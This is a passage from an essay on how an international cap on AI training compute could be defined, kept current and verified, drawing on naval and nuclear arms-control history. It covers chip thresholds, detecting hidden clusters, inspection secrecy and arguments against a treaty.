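The London treaty of 1930 classified a cruiser by the guns it carried, so Japan could design the Mogami class to take larger ones later. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers chips not designed for AI if owners can effectively repurpose them for it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from others, and they rely mainly on the capacity of the whole cluster.

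The draft describes that capacity as "effective" but does not define the word. Chip companies can disable part of a chip, and it matters whether someone could later turn that part back on. Wording like "programmable to have", from the 2022 export rule, would count a chip at the rate it could reach, whatever its current settings.

Gaming cards are harder to deal with, because millions of people own them. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose giving AI chips a tamper-resistant processor that could prove how an owner had used them. They think most treaties could exempt gaming cards, and expect that data-centre inspections and intelligence agencies would quickly notice a government or major company using the cards on a large scale. They also suggest making consumer chips less adaptable, for example through a small tax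 on fast networking.

Exempting consumer cards carries less risk if they are hard to combine into a large cluster. American admirals had a similar worry in 1927 about British merchant ships.

The draft also lets a technical body set up under the agreement approve training runs above 10^24 FLOP for certain purposes, such as medical technology and self-driving cars. A large training run described as medical could start the same kind of argument about purpose as the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk did. Inspectors would be in a better position this time, because developers would have to show them the code and training data before the run began.

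### Keeping the limits current

A warship's fighting power per ton improved slowly, but the FLOP needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen about threefold each year, according to an estimate Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued for three years, a developer with 10^24 FLOP could train a model that would have required 2.7 × 10^25 at the start. To hold ability constant, governments would have to reduce the cluster limit from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by an estimated factor of seven.

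The draft therefore bans research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips. The naval treaties never forbade architects to design better ships. A ban on research would be much harder to verify than a count of chips, since a few people with ordinary computers can develop an algorithm.

Aarne and Petrie are less worried about efficiency. They argue that better algorithms also help the developers with the most computing power, who will stay ahead and can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. This argument is reasonable if an agreement regulates the most advanced models but lets them improve. It gives little reassurance under a fixed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, because nobody could lawfully train the stronger models.

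The agreement would also need to change quickly. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could adjust the thresholds at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and either could veto a change. If algorithms improved threefold each year, they would improve by about 9 per cent in 30 days and 27-fold in the three years between review conferences.

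The technical body could propose changes between conferences, but a government that benefited from an outdated threshold could keep it by refusing to approve a new one. Even when no other government could veto its changes, the American government took a year to fix its 2022 export rule and about 18 more months to restrict the H20.

Companies respond to new limits faster than navies did. By August 2025, Nvidia was preparing a chip to fit the limits of that April, while the Mogami took 45 months to build. But owners replace AI chips after a few years, whereas the naval treaties assumed that a cruiser would serve for twenty years. If a treaty's definition proved faulty, the chips designed around it would not remain useful for long after the parties fixed it.

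### Finding small clusters

Sixteen accelerators fit in two servers, which makes them much easier to hide than a warship or a missile silo. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers, which are conspicuous on a building of that size. The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a whole site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

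In one test, a program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But 10 megawatts is 625 times the power of a cluster at the limit of 16 H100s.

The intermediate cases matter most. The table shows how long hidden clusters of different sizes, running 16-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak rate, would need to reach the lowest and highest compute thresholds in the proposed bans.

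| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 234 days | 640 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 64 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 6.4 years |

To enforce a ban at 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to find clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, which they probably cannot do by satellite. A ban at 10^27 would be much easier to enforce, because any cluster that could break it within a year or two would be large enough to see. The stricter limit therefore offers more protection in theory but needs much better inspection. Under the strict draft, enforcement would also rely on sales records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

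Investigators can use records to trace most chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for, which is still enough for many hidden clusters of 1,000 chips.

Mass production does help inspectors in one respect, because they can test a sample. Aarne and Petrie consider inspectors who examine one chip in every thousand. If a manufacturer has tampered with 1,000 chips, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is:

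1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 per cent

With 5,000 altered chips, the chance is above 99 per cent. Inspectors could not have used this method on Japan's twelve heavy cruisers, although they could have weighed all twelve if Japan had let them in.

### Definitions that both governments accept

The United States and China have not begun to negotiate a compute cap, and they do not yet use the same name for the technology. After the September 2026 summit, the White House announced that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", as Berkowitz reported. But the Chinese statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In its 1972 unilateral statement on heavy missiles, the United States likewise announced a definition that the Soviet Union had not adopted.

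Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, while the White House uses the term for AI in general. The difference hardly matters in an exchange of views, but a treaty banning "super intelligence" could mean either a narrow prohibition or the end of the AI industry, depending on the definition.

*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify for the new reporting channel. The Standing Consultative Commission had a broader task, since either government could bring it any ambiguous case. A compute treaty would need a body more like the commission, especially in the treaty's first years.

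Daley recommends that American and Chinese experts test monitoring methods together before their governments commit to positions. He points to a group of scientists that spent two decades developing ideas for verifying a nuclear test ban, ideas that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later used. He thinks a similar group for AI would have to work much faster. The history of SALT I supports his advice about timing, since the Soviet Union was already developing the SS-19 when it discussed a definition of heavy missiles with the United States.

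China has a similar interest in how a treaty counts chips, because Huawei and other Chinese companies make their own. The draft measures them against an American chip, Nvidia's H100. The treaty's memory limit allows at most ten of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, which together do about half as much arithmetic as 16 H100s, so Chinese negotiators might object. Britain and the United States disagreed about cruisers in 1927 for much the same reason. But the limit also allows at most nine of Nvidia's newer H200s, which do only slightly more arithmetic than the ten Ascends. It therefore favours older chips more than it favours American ones.

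### Inspection, secrecy and cheating

Daley thinks verification demands can escalate. Inspectors checking the size of a training run may also learn how a laboratory works, which of its chips serve the military, and how quickly the country could expand its computing capacity. The inspected government therefore restricts access. The other side then doubts its compliance more, and politicians there demand stricter inspections, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI can make this worse, because it can extract more secrets from the same records. The dispute over coded missile-test data in the 1980s deadlocked in a similar way, because the Americans could not ask for the missing data without revealing what they could intercept.

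Daley's remedy is monitoring that reveals whether a party has complied and as little else as possible, and that lets the inspected party check what the inspectors have collected. He calls this "filterability" and concedes that nobody knows whether it can work against a determined state. The draft by Scher and colleagues has some safeguards of this kind, such as supervised access to training data and a ban on removing it from the site. But it requires the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments. Each government would then have better evidence about the other's compliance, but also more reason to limit what inspectors can see.

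AI chips are harder to inspect than missile silos were, because companies use the same data centres for ordinary business. A government could open a missile base to inspectors without exposing its banks or software companies. Daley compares AI to biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He therefore considers a more modest agreement, in which each country would declare large training runs in advance without having to limit them.

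Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject any agreement with China. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty on American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. They add that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up. They also think limits based on counting don't suit AI, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email without any change an inspector could see.

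The naval treaties give some support to the argument that some countries would comply with a compute cap while others cheated. Japan and Italy built cruisers over the weight limit, while the American Pensacola class stayed below it. But nobody inspected those ships. START I had inspectors, and the American government judged that Russia had kept to the treaty's central limits. The record therefore suggests that a government is likely to cheat when it expects no inspection. Unequal compliance is a strong objection to a treaty without inspections, but a weaker one to a treaty with inspectors in every large data centre.

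The argument about catching up is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan, but accept it because they consider superintelligence a threat to everyone. Daley doubts that a country would agree to be monitored if it expected its lead to give it a decisive and lasting advantage.

The objection about counting is weaker because it confuses training with use. The draft limits how models are trained, not what people do with them, so it doesn't matter that an inspector cannot tell from a chip count whether someone is using a model to write briefs or fraudulent emails. But this leaves a different gap, since a ban on new training would not stop anyone from using a model that already exists. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities,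 as Dodge and Hochberg recount.

Scher and colleagues justified their focus on training partly because they judged, in August 2025, that running existing models did not obviously seem enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. If models could do this, they warned, governments would also have to restrict their use, which would require more intrusive inspections. A treaty that limits only training can achieve less the longer governments wait.

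Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access rather than pursue a treaty. They cite estimates that the West's control over these inputs could last five to ten years. They also say the current controls leak badly. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that reportedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of procurement documents found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

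A stricter policy of denial would therefore also need a clear definition of which chips it covers and a reliable way to trace them. Unlike a treaty, it would give China no reason to help, and it would not limit what American companies could train.
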